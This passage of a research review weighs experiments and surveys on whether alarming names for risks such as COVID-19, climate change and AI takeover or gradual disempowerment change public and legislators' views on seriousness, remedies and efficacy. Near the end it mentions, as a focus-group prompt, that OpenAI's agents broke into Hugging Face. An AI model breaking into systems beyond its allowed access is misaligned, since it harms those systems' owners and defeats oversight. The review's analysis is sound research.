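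"Battle" seemed to reassure Republicans. On a scale from 1 to 100, they rated the speed of the virus's spread at 77 when they read about a battle and 88 when they read about a struggle, while Democrats gave about 88 for both. Only about 50 Republicans took part, so this result needs repeating. Schnepf and Christmann did not test it again in their later experiments.

Those two experiments compared "war" with "struggle" in July 2020. Among 476 Germans, word choice had no overall effect on fear, perceived spread or support for restrictions. "War" did slightly better in a story about a doctor and "struggle" in a factual report, but this pattern did not appear in the American experiment.

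In Schnepf and Christmann's study, 430 Americans were equally afraid whether they read "war" or "struggle". But those who read "struggle", the less alarming word, thought the virus was spreading faster and rated selective curfews higher, at 7.43 on a nine-point scale compared with 6.85 among those who read "war". The difference was about 0.34 standard deviations, a small-to-medium effect. Schnepf and Christmann call this a measure of policy support, but the scale ran from "not at all useful" to "very useful", so it is closer to a measure of perceived efficacy than almost anything else in this literature.

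The experiment had no version with plain wording, so it cannot show whether "war" lowered people's confidence in curfews or "struggle" raised it. Schnepf and Christmann suspect that the two words affect who people think has to act. In follow-up surveys of 237 Germans and 200 Americans, people in both countries associated war more with the government's responsibility and struggle more with their own. Someone who thinks of a pandemic as the government's war may see less point in staying at home. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested this explanation.

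The best evidence that alarming language can weaken belief that action will work comes from research on cancer. Panzeri and colleagues describe experiments by David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz in which people who read about cancer presented as a battle were more likely to see treatment as difficult and likely to fail. But unlike officials considering climate or AI policy, people facing cancer must endure the treatment themselves, so the metaphor may make them think of what they stand to suffer.

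### "Chinese virus" and the naming of diseases

A name can also suggest whom to blame. *Exploring U.S. Shifts in Anti-Asian Sentiment with the Emergence of COVID-19* describes tweets from early 2020 in which arguments over "Chinese virus" appeared alongside blame of China's government, racist abuse and calls to bomb the country. Some of the hostility spread to Vietnamese and Korean people. *Communicative Blame in Online Communication of the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that "Wuhan pneumonia" was common in online posts and warns that it may have encouraged xenophobia. Neither paper shows that these names caused hostility, because people who already blamed China had a reason to use them.

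*COVID-19, Coronavirus, Wuhan Virus, or China Virus?* (Masters-Waage, Jha and Reb, 2020) describes two experiments on the disease's name. In April 2020, the researchers randomly assigned 504 people in the United States, Canada and India to read an article that called it "COVID-19", "coronavirus" or "Wuhan virus". Participants then rated their feelings toward Chinese people and their own anxiety, and estimated how contagious and deadly the virus was. In August the researchers repeated the experiment with 412 people in the United States and India and added the name "China virus".

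The names had no detectable effect on prejudice or on how serious people thought the virus was in either experiment. In the first, the prejudice results were about 21 times as likely if the name had no effect as if it had one, and the anxiety results were about 43 times as likely. The evidence was weaker for beliefs about how contagious the virus was, where the results were about 4 times as likely. Political leaning did not change the result for prejudice. The researchers did not ask about remedies, so the study does not show whether "China virus" would raise support for measures such as a travel ban.

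By April 2020 nearly everyone knew where the outbreak had begun, so participants learned nothing new from the name "Wuhan virus". A name might have more effect when it contains the only information people have about a disease. Masters-Waage and colleagues cite research in which people reacted differently to "gout" and "urate crystal arthritis", and a patient can learn something about the cause from the second name.

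The World Health Organization (WHO) had tried to prevent such problems in 2015 with rules for naming new human diseases. It advises scientists to describe the symptoms, the people affected or the cause in neutral terms, and to avoid places, personal names, animals, foods and occupations. It also advises against words that provoke undue fear, such as "fatal" and "unknown", whereas some climate campaigners prefer an alarming word, "emergency".

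The WHO was concerned that disease names could lead to harmful responses as well as stigma. Keiji Fukuda, then an assistant director-general, said that disease names had created unjustified barriers to travel and trade and could "trigger needless slaughtering of food animals". In 2009, for example, Egypt ordered the slaughter of its roughly 300,000 pigs in response to "swine flu", although people were catching the virus from one another. The name seems to have misled officials, but the virus did carry genes from pig viruses, so they might have made the same mistake if it had been called something else.

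Old names were harder to control. *COVID-19, Framing and Naming a Pandemic* notes that monkeypox was named after outbreaks in research monkeys, though the disease is often associated with African rodents. In November 2022, after reports of racist and stigmatizing language during a worldwide outbreak, the WHO recommended "mpox" instead. It allowed both names for a year to avoid confusion during the outbreak.

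Even a new disease may have a popular name before it has an official one. The WHO announced "COVID-19" on February 11, 2020, but "Wuhan virus" had been circulating since December, and "coronavirus" remained the most common search term. The WHO's naming rules are a reasonable precaution, since a neutral name has little downside if scientists choose it early. But the experiments by Masters-Waage and colleagues give no reason to think that correcting a name later will undo much prejudice.

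### Which of the three moved

The table sorts the main experiments by what they measured. A dash means no result for that outcome, and "policy" covers both general support for action and the choice between remedies.

| Experiment | Comparison | Seriousness | Policy | Perceived efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuldt and colleagues | "Global warming" or "climate change" | Fewer Republicans believed in "global warming" | — | — |
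| Feldman and Hart, 2021 | "Crisis" or "emergency" or "change" | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Bruine de Bruin and colleagues | Newer or familiar climate terms | No increase | No increase | — |
| Flusberg and colleagues | War or race | Higher with "war" | — | — |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes-or-no or gradual data | Higher with yes-or-no data | — | — |
| Formanski and colleagues | Nonlinear or linear change | — | — | No difference |
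| Panzeri and colleagues | War or plain language | — | No overall effect | — |
| Schnepf and Christmann, Germany | "War" or "struggle" | No effect | No overall effect | No overall effect, on the same question |
| Schnepf and Christmann, US, July 2020 | "War" or "struggle" | Same fear, but spread seemed slower with "war" | Lower with "war" | Lower with "war", on the same question |
| Masters-Waage and colleagues | Place name or scientific name | No effect | — | — |

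Alarming names most often changed how serious people thought the problem was, though not reliably and not always in the direction communicators wanted. When they did, policy preferences rarely changed too. No alarming name made people more confident that action could work. There is also little sign that such names make people fatalistic, except in the cancer research and the American result for "war", which was not compared with a plain wording.

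In the cases of climate and COVID-19, these results favor the skeptics, but almost everyone had heard about both subjects for months or years. The results are weaker evidence about a risk that most people have never heard described.

News about people taking action did change perceived efficacy. Advocates of a new name for an AI risk could therefore do more for officials' confidence by describing a response that might work than by promoting the name. This is easier for takeover, where developers can point to tests and shutdown mechanisms, than for gradual disempowerment, which still lacks a concrete plan.

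## Do policymakers respond to wording as the public does?

The experiments on crime, climate and COVID-19 tested students, ordinary citizens and online volunteers, few of whom will ever make policy. Anyone who uses the results to choose a name for an AI risk is assuming that policymakers respond to wording much as other people do.

### Why officials might be different

An official who has worked on a subject for years has usually heard several descriptions of it and knows facts that a single word leaves out. Legislators also rarely judge a text without help from others. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) examined staff briefings, cues from colleagues and group discussion as three common sources of information about bills. For this research, Zelizer briefed about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on randomly chosen real bills. In an interview with Zelizer, the Niskanen Center,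 a think tank, said one lesson was that lawmakers take their cues from the best-informed members. A name may therefore reach most of a legislature secondhand, after an aide or a colleague has added facts and a recommendation.

Because of party discipline, a legislator who finds the word "takeover" alarming may still vote with the party leadership. Officials also answer for the results of what they do, which gives them a reason to look past the wording. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) points out that most people think about childcare in terms of their own family's needs, while a legislator has to consider how a system would work for a whole population, what it would cost and what its political consequences would be.

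However, legislators deal with far more subjects than they can master, and AI is a new one, so they may lack the expertise that could protect them from a misleading label. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials in American counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 2023. They found that 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed.

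Accountability might even give names more influence, because officials care how voters will react. But officials sometimes misjudge those reactions. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, found that American foreign policy elites underestimated how much the public responds to cues from international organizations and thought the public was more inward-looking than it was. An official could therefore adopt or avoid a name for an AI risk because they expect a public reaction that would never happen.

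### The same experiments on elites and the public

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer gathered 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. Across the studies, researchers had randomly varied 162 factors, called treatments. Kertzer compared each treatment's effect on elites with its effect on the public.

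The two effects differed significantly for 39 of the 162 treatments, or 24%. With that many comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about eight would appear to differ by chance. Kertzer therefore corrected for this with a stricter threshold, under which only a small share of the differences flagged should be false alarms. After the correction, 19 remained, or 12%.

Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of 5,741 elites and 20,479 members of the public, in surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers, where 1 means they follow exactly the same pattern, ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across years, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after Kertzer adjusted for demographic differences. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) quotes Kertzer's conclusion that many gaps in attitudes are due to "basic compositional differences" rather than expertise.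 In other words, officials often disagree with the average voter because their backgrounds differ, and voters with backgrounds like theirs tend to agree with them.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, checked both results. The result about opinions held up well. Among participants in each experiment who received no treatment, the opinions of elites and the public had a correlation of 0.87, on topics that went beyond foreign policy.

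The result about treatments was less secure. Guntermann and Lenz judged that 23 of the 162 treatments did not belong in the comparison because they were placebos, were not political, or only checked whether participants had noticed something. They then combined similar treatments from the same study, which makes real differences easier to detect. The table shows the number of treatments for which elites and the public differed after correction. The fourth row onward uses the combined treatments.

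| Treatments compared | Number | Elites and public differed |
|---|---|---|
| Kertzer's original set | 162 | 19 (12%) |
| Without the 23 exclusions | 139 | 16 (12%) |
| Similar treatments combined | 90 | 21 (23%) |
| More than 50 elites took part | 69 | 18 (26%) |
| Researchers checked that the treatment registered | 13 | 6 (46%) |
| Treatment clearly affected the public | 28 | 12 (43%) |
| Treatment clearly affected elites | 30 | 19 (63%) |

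Guntermann and Lenz still consider the overall finding robust, since elites and the public did not differ significantly in most cases. They worry mainly that so few treatments had a clear effect on either group. If neither group paid attention to an experiment, both effects would be near zero and would match, but that match would not show how officials respond to a message they have taken in.

The high percentages in the last two rows probably exaggerate the gap. Many elite samples are small, and a small sample usually produces a statistically significant effect only when chance has pushed the estimate up. Selecting the treatments that clearly affected elites therefore also selects cases in which elites appear to differ from the public. Guntermann and Lenz caution that the numbers are too small for strong conclusions.

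The experiments covered many kinds of political decisions, so they give no separate estimate of the effect of labels. They still make it reasonable to start by assuming that officials respond to a word about as much as the public does, which is very little on average. The response in a particular case could well be larger or smaller.

### Emails about AI to 7,300 legislative offices

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a large experiment that tested how officials respond to messages about AI itself during their ordinary work. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators. Each email contained some information and an invitation to a webinar on AI for legislators.

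Schiff and Schiff randomly assigned each office one of six emails, which combined three kinds of content with two issue frames. The content was a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as the control, only the think tank's background and a link to its website. One frame stressed economic and technological competition, and its story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. The other frame stressed AI's social and ethical effects, and its story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

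The researchers measured engagement by recording whether anyone clicked through to the story or fact sheet, registered for the webinar or attended it. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the journal article on the experiment, reports that engagement was 28% higher with expert information and 34% higher with a story than in the control group. These are relative increases, not percentage points.

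Schiff and Schiff consider stories and expert information equally effective, which surprised them because people in AI policy value technical expertise so highly. Legislators of either party were also equally interested in the two issue frames. Offices engaged more in well-resourced legislatures and in states with little experience of AI policy.

Engagement with a story doesn't show how a legislator would vote or which remedy they prefer. A legislator might open the story about Williams because they want to ban facial recognition, or because they expect to argue against a ban. Legislators could have clicked on the China story and the Williams story at the same rate and still come away wanting different laws. The experiment therefore can't show whether the frames affected what officials thought should be done.

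The increase over the control group is also hard to attribute to how the emails presented AI. The control emails may have drawn fewer clicks because a link to an organization's website is less interesting than a story or fact sheet about AI. Some of the clicks may also have come from aides, since the emails went to legislative offices. Aides often decide what a legislator reads, so it would be useful to know how they responded, but the click data do not show who clicked.

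### A story that lowered support

Winett and colleagues measured what legislators wanted. In late 2019 they invited all 7,387 state and territorial legislators with a working email address to take a survey on childcare, and analyzed 623 responses. One group read a 671-word story about Alisha and Jason, a couple in Denver who could not find affordable care for their two young children. A second group read a plain argument for the same three policies: subsidies for families, incentives for companies to open more good childcare centers, and incentives to train staff and pay them a living wage. A third group read the argument followed by a shorter version of the story, and a control group read nothing.

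The legislators then rated their support for the policies on a seven-point scale. They also rated how likely they were to discuss each policy with colleagues, introduce it for debate or ask a staffer for a brief on it. Winett and colleagues had registered in advance their prediction that the story would raise support, but they found that stories could fail to raise it and could even reduce it.

In the team's earlier work, a story built around the same value, that every family should have what it needs, had increased public support for childcare policies. Advocates who tested such a message on voters and then took it to a legislature could therefore have hurt their cause. One possible reason is that legislators reading about a sympathetic couple think of the cost of helping every such couple in the state. Most had also stated a position on the policies a few minutes earlier and may have resisted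 what looked like an attempt to manipulate them.

The participants were not typical of legislators. The analysis included fewer than one in ten of those invited, and Republicans and men were less likely to respond. This limits how widely the result applies, but it does not explain the result, because the researchers assigned the messages at random.

In the emails, stories made legislative offices more likely to click on a link about AI, but in the childcare survey, a story made legislators less favorable to a policy, or at least no more favorable. An advocate who counted only clicks might therefore mistake attention for agreement.

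In the 1990s, the linguists George Lakoff and Joseph Grady warned that the word "childcare" makes people think of babysitting, or of storing children safely while their parents work, and so obscures the case for paying for trained teachers. Their argument is a real policy example of the claim that a name leads people to a particular remedy. Winett and colleagues mention the argument, but the 2019 experiment did not test it, because it did not compare "childcare" with another term.

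### Officials and expert evidence

If the skeptics are right, officials will respond to facts more than to names. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) supports part of this prediction, that officials respond to facts. In a national survey, Lee showed local and state policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates. Some findings suited Republicans and others suited Democrats. Lee compared officials who had seen a finding with officials who had not, and compared the same officials before and after they saw it.

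Policymakers moved both their beliefs and their policy preferences toward the evidence, whether or not it favored their side. This suggests that officials will revise a mistaken view when given a good reason, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct a misleading label.

Lee's result may be less encouraging for gradual disempowerment. Lee used findings that experts had already established, whereas researchers still disagree about how likely gradual disempowerment is and have no concrete plan for preventing it. An official who asks what works will find little evidence, and until there is more, the name may be much of what they have to go on.

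### Whose frames Congress took up

Researchers can also study officials by tracking the language they use. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag "#AI" from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keyword lists to identify three frames: innovation, ethics and competition with other countries.

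Congress seemed to follow the public in how much it discussed AI overall. In weeks when public messages about AI were one standard deviation above their usual level, members of Congress posted about 22% more messages about AI than their weekly average of 6.7. The increase was similar for the innovation frame (20%). It was smaller for the ethics (13%) and competition (4%) frames, and chance could explain both.

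Schiff concludes that the public had no special influence on how much attention Congress paid to the ethics of AI, but the data can't rule out some influence. Members posted only about two messages a week using the ethics frame, which leaves little to analyze, and the estimate for ethics is not far below the one for innovation. Schiff also warns against treating these links as cause and effect, since a news event could have prompted the public and Congress to post in the same week.

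The ethics frame nevertheless spread quickly in Congress. It appeared in almost none of the members' messages about AI at the start of 2017 and in about half by the end of 2019. Among the public, its share rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%, so members must have picked it up somewhere else. Academics, advocacy groups and companies had been promoting AI ethics, and the *Times* was giving it more coverage, but Schiff did not measure the influence of outside groups directly. In an earlier dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), Schiff judged that experts were mainly setting the agenda for AI policy and that officials' interest in ethics was partly superficial.

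If that is right, names for AI risks will probably reach Congress from specialists rather than voters. "Gradual disempowerment" could then influence policy even if most of the public never hears it. Still, members who adopt a frame in their messages may not adopt the remedies it implies. Congress talked much more about AI ethics in 2019 than in 2017 but did not pass a comprehensive law on AI.

### When a word signals a party

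Officials may be more sensitive than the public to words associated with one side of an existing dispute. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) traces five AI bills through three state legislatures between 2019 and 2022. The clearest example is an Idaho bill on software that courts use to help decide whether to release defendants before trial.

Supporters of the bill first argued that such software could be racially biased. Opponents replied that the bias was speculative and that the existing bail system was unfair in its own way. The bill's Republican sponsor then described the problem as a lack of transparency, saying that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The legislature passed the amended bill unanimously.

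The bill's remedy changed along with the description of the problem, so either change may have won over the opponents. The original bill would have required proof that the software was free from bias. The final version dropped that requirement and only opened the software's documents and data to public inspection. Some legislators had doubted that anyone could provide the proof. They may have voted for the final version because its rule was easier to meet, and cared little about how its supporters described the problem.

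The other cases followed a similar pattern. Illinois legislators from both parties backed a 2019 law that made employers tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, a bloc of Republicans opposed an amendment that returned to bias and required employers to report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 bill about racial discrimination in insurance passed on a party-line vote. The next year, a facial recognition bill, whose supporters raised discrimination as one problem among several, won over some of the insurance bill's critics. But six academics had testified for the facial recognition bill and none for the insurance bill, so their testimony could also explain the difference.

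Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI bills attract support from both parties more easily when they address a new problem, such as software nobody can inspect, than an old one the parties already fight over. This could matter for gradual disempowerment because it involves jobs, welfare and the size of the state. A description that begins with lost jobs might lead legislators to take their usual sides on labor policy before they consider what is new about the risk.

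### What officials already believed about AI

Officials already have opinions about AI when they encounter these names. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

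That 18-point increase in support for regulation is as large as the biggest gap between "beast" and "virus" in the original crime experiments, although the technology's name didn't change. Hatz and colleagues can't be certain that ChatGPT caused the increase, but events and experience are a more likely explanation than wording.

Many of the officials already expected harms that resemble parts of gradual disempowerment. Across the two surveys, 53% thought AI would threaten American democracy and 48% thought it would reduce jobs in their area. Most supported retraining for workers (76%) and rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair (72%), but 58% rejected a universal basic income.

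Among the public, Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar effects from AI but disagreed more about what to do. Jacobson and colleagues found the same pattern among state legislators they surveyed in late 2021 and early 2022. About 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the view that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern over the view that they will not be too difficult to address. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Agreement that a risk is serious therefore does not produce agreement on a remedy among officials either, and a name that only raised alarm would leave most of the dispute unresolved.

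Only 129 legislators answered that survey, about 2% of those invited. In a more recent informal poll, taken after a session at a 2024 conference of state legislators, 87% of those present said their state's laws were inadequate to deter the threat AI could pose to elections, State Affairs reported. But people who chose to attend the session may be more worried than their colleagues. Opinion may also have changed since these surveys. Local officials' views changed a lot in the year between Hatz and colleagues' two survey waves, and states have since passed the first laws on catastrophic risk.

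### What is known and what is inferred

Direct evidence shows that officials pay attention to stories about AI as readily as to expert information, and that they revise their policy preferences when they see established findings. It also shows that a story that seems likely to persuade them can have the opposite effect, and that their views on regulating AI differ by party even when their worries do not.

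The effect of a label on policymakers has to be inferred, because Schiff and Schiff, Lee, and Winett and colleagues all varied whole messages, and none of them gave officials the same risk under two names. They also did not ask directly whether officials thought any remedy for an AI risk could succeed. Winett and colleagues came closest, asking legislators whether state spending on childcare would be wasteful. The evidence that alarming names have little effect on perceived efficacy comes almost entirely from members of the public reading about climate change and COVID-19.

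The inference is safest for a familiar subject on which officials have facts, staff and a party position. It is much less safe for a new term on a subject that half of them say they don't understand, and the experience with childcare suggests that wording could even move officials in a different direction from the public. The inference is also uncertain for the aides and advisers who draft the options. The crime experiments suggest that a name would have the most influence when options are being drafted, but the experiments on American policymakers were designed to study the people who later choose among them.

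## Do names for AI risk change which policies people support?

Studies of AI itself should be better evidence than studies of crime or the climate, but most of them do not test names. Testing a name means giving everyone the same facts and changing only the word for them. Most AI studies instead give people different facts. One group might read that AI could wipe out humanity, and another that it discriminates against job applicants. If the groups then want different policies, the reason may be that they read about different dangers, so the result is poor evidence about names.

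Comparing ordinary opinion polls does not test the effect of either themes or names. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) collected five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls worded the question differently, but they also had different pollsters and respondents, so it is unclear how much of the 22-point range comes from wording. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that survey results on AI depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, whom they ask and when.

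### "Killer robots" and "autonomous weapons"

One of the clearest tests of a name's effect is from 2013, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was seeking a treaty that would require human involvement in every decision to kill. Critics accused the campaign of scare tactics. Carpenter (2013), in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*, used a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans to test whether the name made a difference.

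Everyone first read that several nations were developing robotic weapons that could choose targets and fire without a human. Half then said how they felt about such "robotic weapons", and half about "lethal robots". Next, people said whether they supported a campaign, which one version of the question called "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" and the other called "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". Both versions described the proposed treaty in the same words.

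Overall, 55% opposed the weapons and 53% supported the campaign. Carpenter reported on the politics blog Duck of Minerva that the wording barely changed either answer, and that any difference was within the survey's margin of error.

The 3.6-point margin of error is for the whole sample. For a comparison between two groups of 500, it is six or seven points. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but it could have missed a shift of five points, the best estimate from the crime experiments. Participants also knew what the weapons did before they judged the campaign, whereas an official may hear only the name. And they judged a single remedy, so the survey could not show whether "killer robots" would make people prefer a ban to another remedy, such as export controls.

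Carpenter thought the name did affect media coverage, and people in the campaign said that attracting the media had always been its main purpose. A name could therefore help put a risk on the political agenda without changing what anyone wants done about it.

Hou and colleagues also kept the facts the same in their experiment and found that human-like language about AI had little or no effect on readers' views. They did not ask readers which policies they preferred.

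### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing social biases. If they are right, a catastrophic name for AI risk could weaken support for addressing those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim with three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024, and registered their predictions in advance.

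Participants saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about either the existential risks of AI, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi designed the study to test the effect of the headlines' theme, so they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings. A dash means the article gives no result.

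| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | — | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | — | — | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | — | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | — | — | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
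| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they were testing 69 hypotheses. Only three effects in the table are statistically significant after the adjustment: the increases of 0.28 and 0.25 for existential harm and 0.18 for immediate harm. Reading about catastrophe made it seem somewhat more plausible and, if anything, made present harms seem more plausible too.

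The best evidence for the critics is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051). But the third experiment was larger and found a slight rise. Its published p-value implies that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Worrying about one danger does not seem to leave people less able to worry about others.

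Whichever headlines they read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd because existential harms could include human extinction. Perhaps some participants found existential harms too far-fetched to take the question about their impact seriously.

These ratings all concern seriousness. Hoes and Gilardi also measured willingness to support a petition for responsible AI development and, in the second experiment, support for AI governance, but they report no results for either in the article. The article therefore provides no evidence that existential-risk stories change which policies people want.

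Institutions could become distracted even if individuals do not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings do not show what happens to official agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A committee with time for only one hearing on AI might hold it on extinction, even if every member is still as worried about discrimination as before.

### What makes a message "compelling"

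Campaigners want to know which dangers rouse the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

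"Best" here refers only to a relative ranking. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Forcing a choice separates messages that people might all have rated highly on an ordinary scale, but it also means some theme has to come last even if all six would persuade most people. The researchers wanted to find messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they did not measure whether anyone did so or which policies people supported.

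Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, openly aim to mobilize the public so that politicians face demand for measures against AI risks, including catastrophic ones. They had already argued from psychology and polling that extinction is a poor subject for a mass campaign, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They present the message test as validation of that argument. The test supports their prediction that extinction would do badly, but does not support any particular explanation for why.

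Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could also lower its average. This happened to mental health, where one message about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real" did very badly. Without it, people picked the mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than how a message presents it, and the consistently good results for messages about children fit that conclusion. But the mental health result shows that wording can still matter a good deal within a theme.

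Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, although such weapons could also kill enormous numbers of people. The problem with the existential-risk messages may therefore have been vagueness more than severity. If so, a specific account of how AI could cause a catastrophe might do better than the word "extinction".

The jobs messages succeeded, but people in focus groups rarely saw the risk to their own jobs as a political matter. They cared deeply about jobs, but often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Advocates who describe gradual disempowerment mainly as job loss might get people's attention, but those people might still look for a private remedy rather than a public one.

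### Ceding control, superintelligence and concentrated power

A study for the website Clearer Thinking comes closer to comparing the AI pathways themselves. Travis M., in *Study Report*, describes a survey of 403 Americans in October 2025 who rated 16 possible problems with AI, in random order, from "not at all concerned" (0) to "extremely concerned" (4). Misinformation ranked first, scams and manipulation second, and authoritarian control third. Three of the others resemble pathways to large-scale loss of human influence:

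| Concern | Rank of 16 | Definition, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | 5 | A few people, companies or governments gain disproportionate control by monopolizing advanced AI |
| Ceding of more and more control to AIs | 7 | AI controls more and more of society, and people have less say over decisions and the future |
| Superintelligence | 13 | A hypothetical AI far surpasses people in every domain and gains the power to shape civilization, perhaps harmfully |

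The ranking is weak evidence that the public fears gradual disempowerment more than takeover, because many neighboring items had overlapping margins of error. All three concerns belong to what Travis M. calls a "broad middle group", below the top three items and well above the suffering of AI systems, which came last. On average, people were at least "somewhat concerned" about each of them.

The definitions differ in certainty as well as pace. The one for superintelligence calls it "hypothetical" and says it would "potentially" cause harm, while the one for ceding control describes a process that leads to people having less control. Someone could rate superintelligence lower because the survey made it sound less certain. Because each concern had its own name and its own definition, the ranking can't be used to separate the effect of the name from that of the definition.

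In the study's one randomized comparison, about half the participants read only a short definition of each concern, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer text for ceding control, for instance, mentioned algorithms that choose which advertisements and videos people see. Average concern was 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer descriptions, a difference that chance could explain. A short definition may produce most of the concern that a fuller account would, at least among people who say they already know a moderate amount about AI, as three-quarters of this sample did.

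More conservative participants were slightly less concerned about inequality caused by AI (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16), but political views had no clear link to any of the other 14 concerns. Those 14 included concentration of power, even though the owners of AI companies gaining wealth and gaining power are closely related problems. Advocates who warn about concentrated power instead of "inequality" might therefore avoid a familiar party dispute. This would fit the pattern that Jacobson and colleagues found in state legislatures, but the survey did not test it.

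Concern that AI could end humanity may have become more partisan since Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which date from 2024. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. The headlines used in the experiments might now divide people along political lines.

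### Support for remedies without fear of catastrophe

Unlike these studies, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports which remedies people favored. Engagious held two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they react to each part.

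The first round found support for six policies whether or not participants worried about catastrophic risks in the future:

- the Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks;
- AI companies must report worrying incidents;
- companies must have a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis;
- the United States tightens export controls on AI chips;
- states may pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing;
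- citizens get more say over data centers.

If sound, this result is evidence against the view that the name given to a risk determines which remedy people support. On that view, people want a kill switch because they picture an AI system that someone has to stop. People who found that picture implausible should have been much less inclined to want one, yet Engagious found that they supported the policies too. They may have had other problems in mind. Incident reports, for example, are also useful to someone who worries about privacy or harm to children. Or they may have wanted strict rules for AI in general, since Dreksler and colleagues also found broad public support for careful management and regulation. In either case, people might still support these policies if they pictured a pathway other than "takeover".

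But two people who support all six policies could still rank them differently. One might put the kill switch first and the other data centers, and that order could depend on the danger each had in mind. The list also contained few remedies for gradual disempowerment. Nobody had to choose between testing models and, for instance, limiting how many government decisions AI may make.

There are also good reasons to doubt the result. Engagious does not report the number of participants or any percentages, and people in a focus group can influence one another. It also does not name a client or funder, which matters because the document reads like advice to campaigners. It recommends an order for presenting the case for "safety guardrails" and dismisses many opposing arguments as weak. Participants heard the policies in a script that argued for them, which would tend to raise support among both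 worried and unworried people.

Engagious found it harder to make catastrophe believable. In the first round, it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, it instead described how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. Engagious reports that this had a sizable persuasive effect. The result fits the skeptics' view that facts move people more than words do. But the comparison was not a controlled test, because the rounds were weeks apart and Engagious also changed other parts of the script, for example by acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction.

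The wording of the proposed measures may have mattered more than the wording of the risk. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals accepted the measures but doubted they would work, since companies might break the rules or the government might enforce them incompetently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Renaming the risk would not address these doubts.

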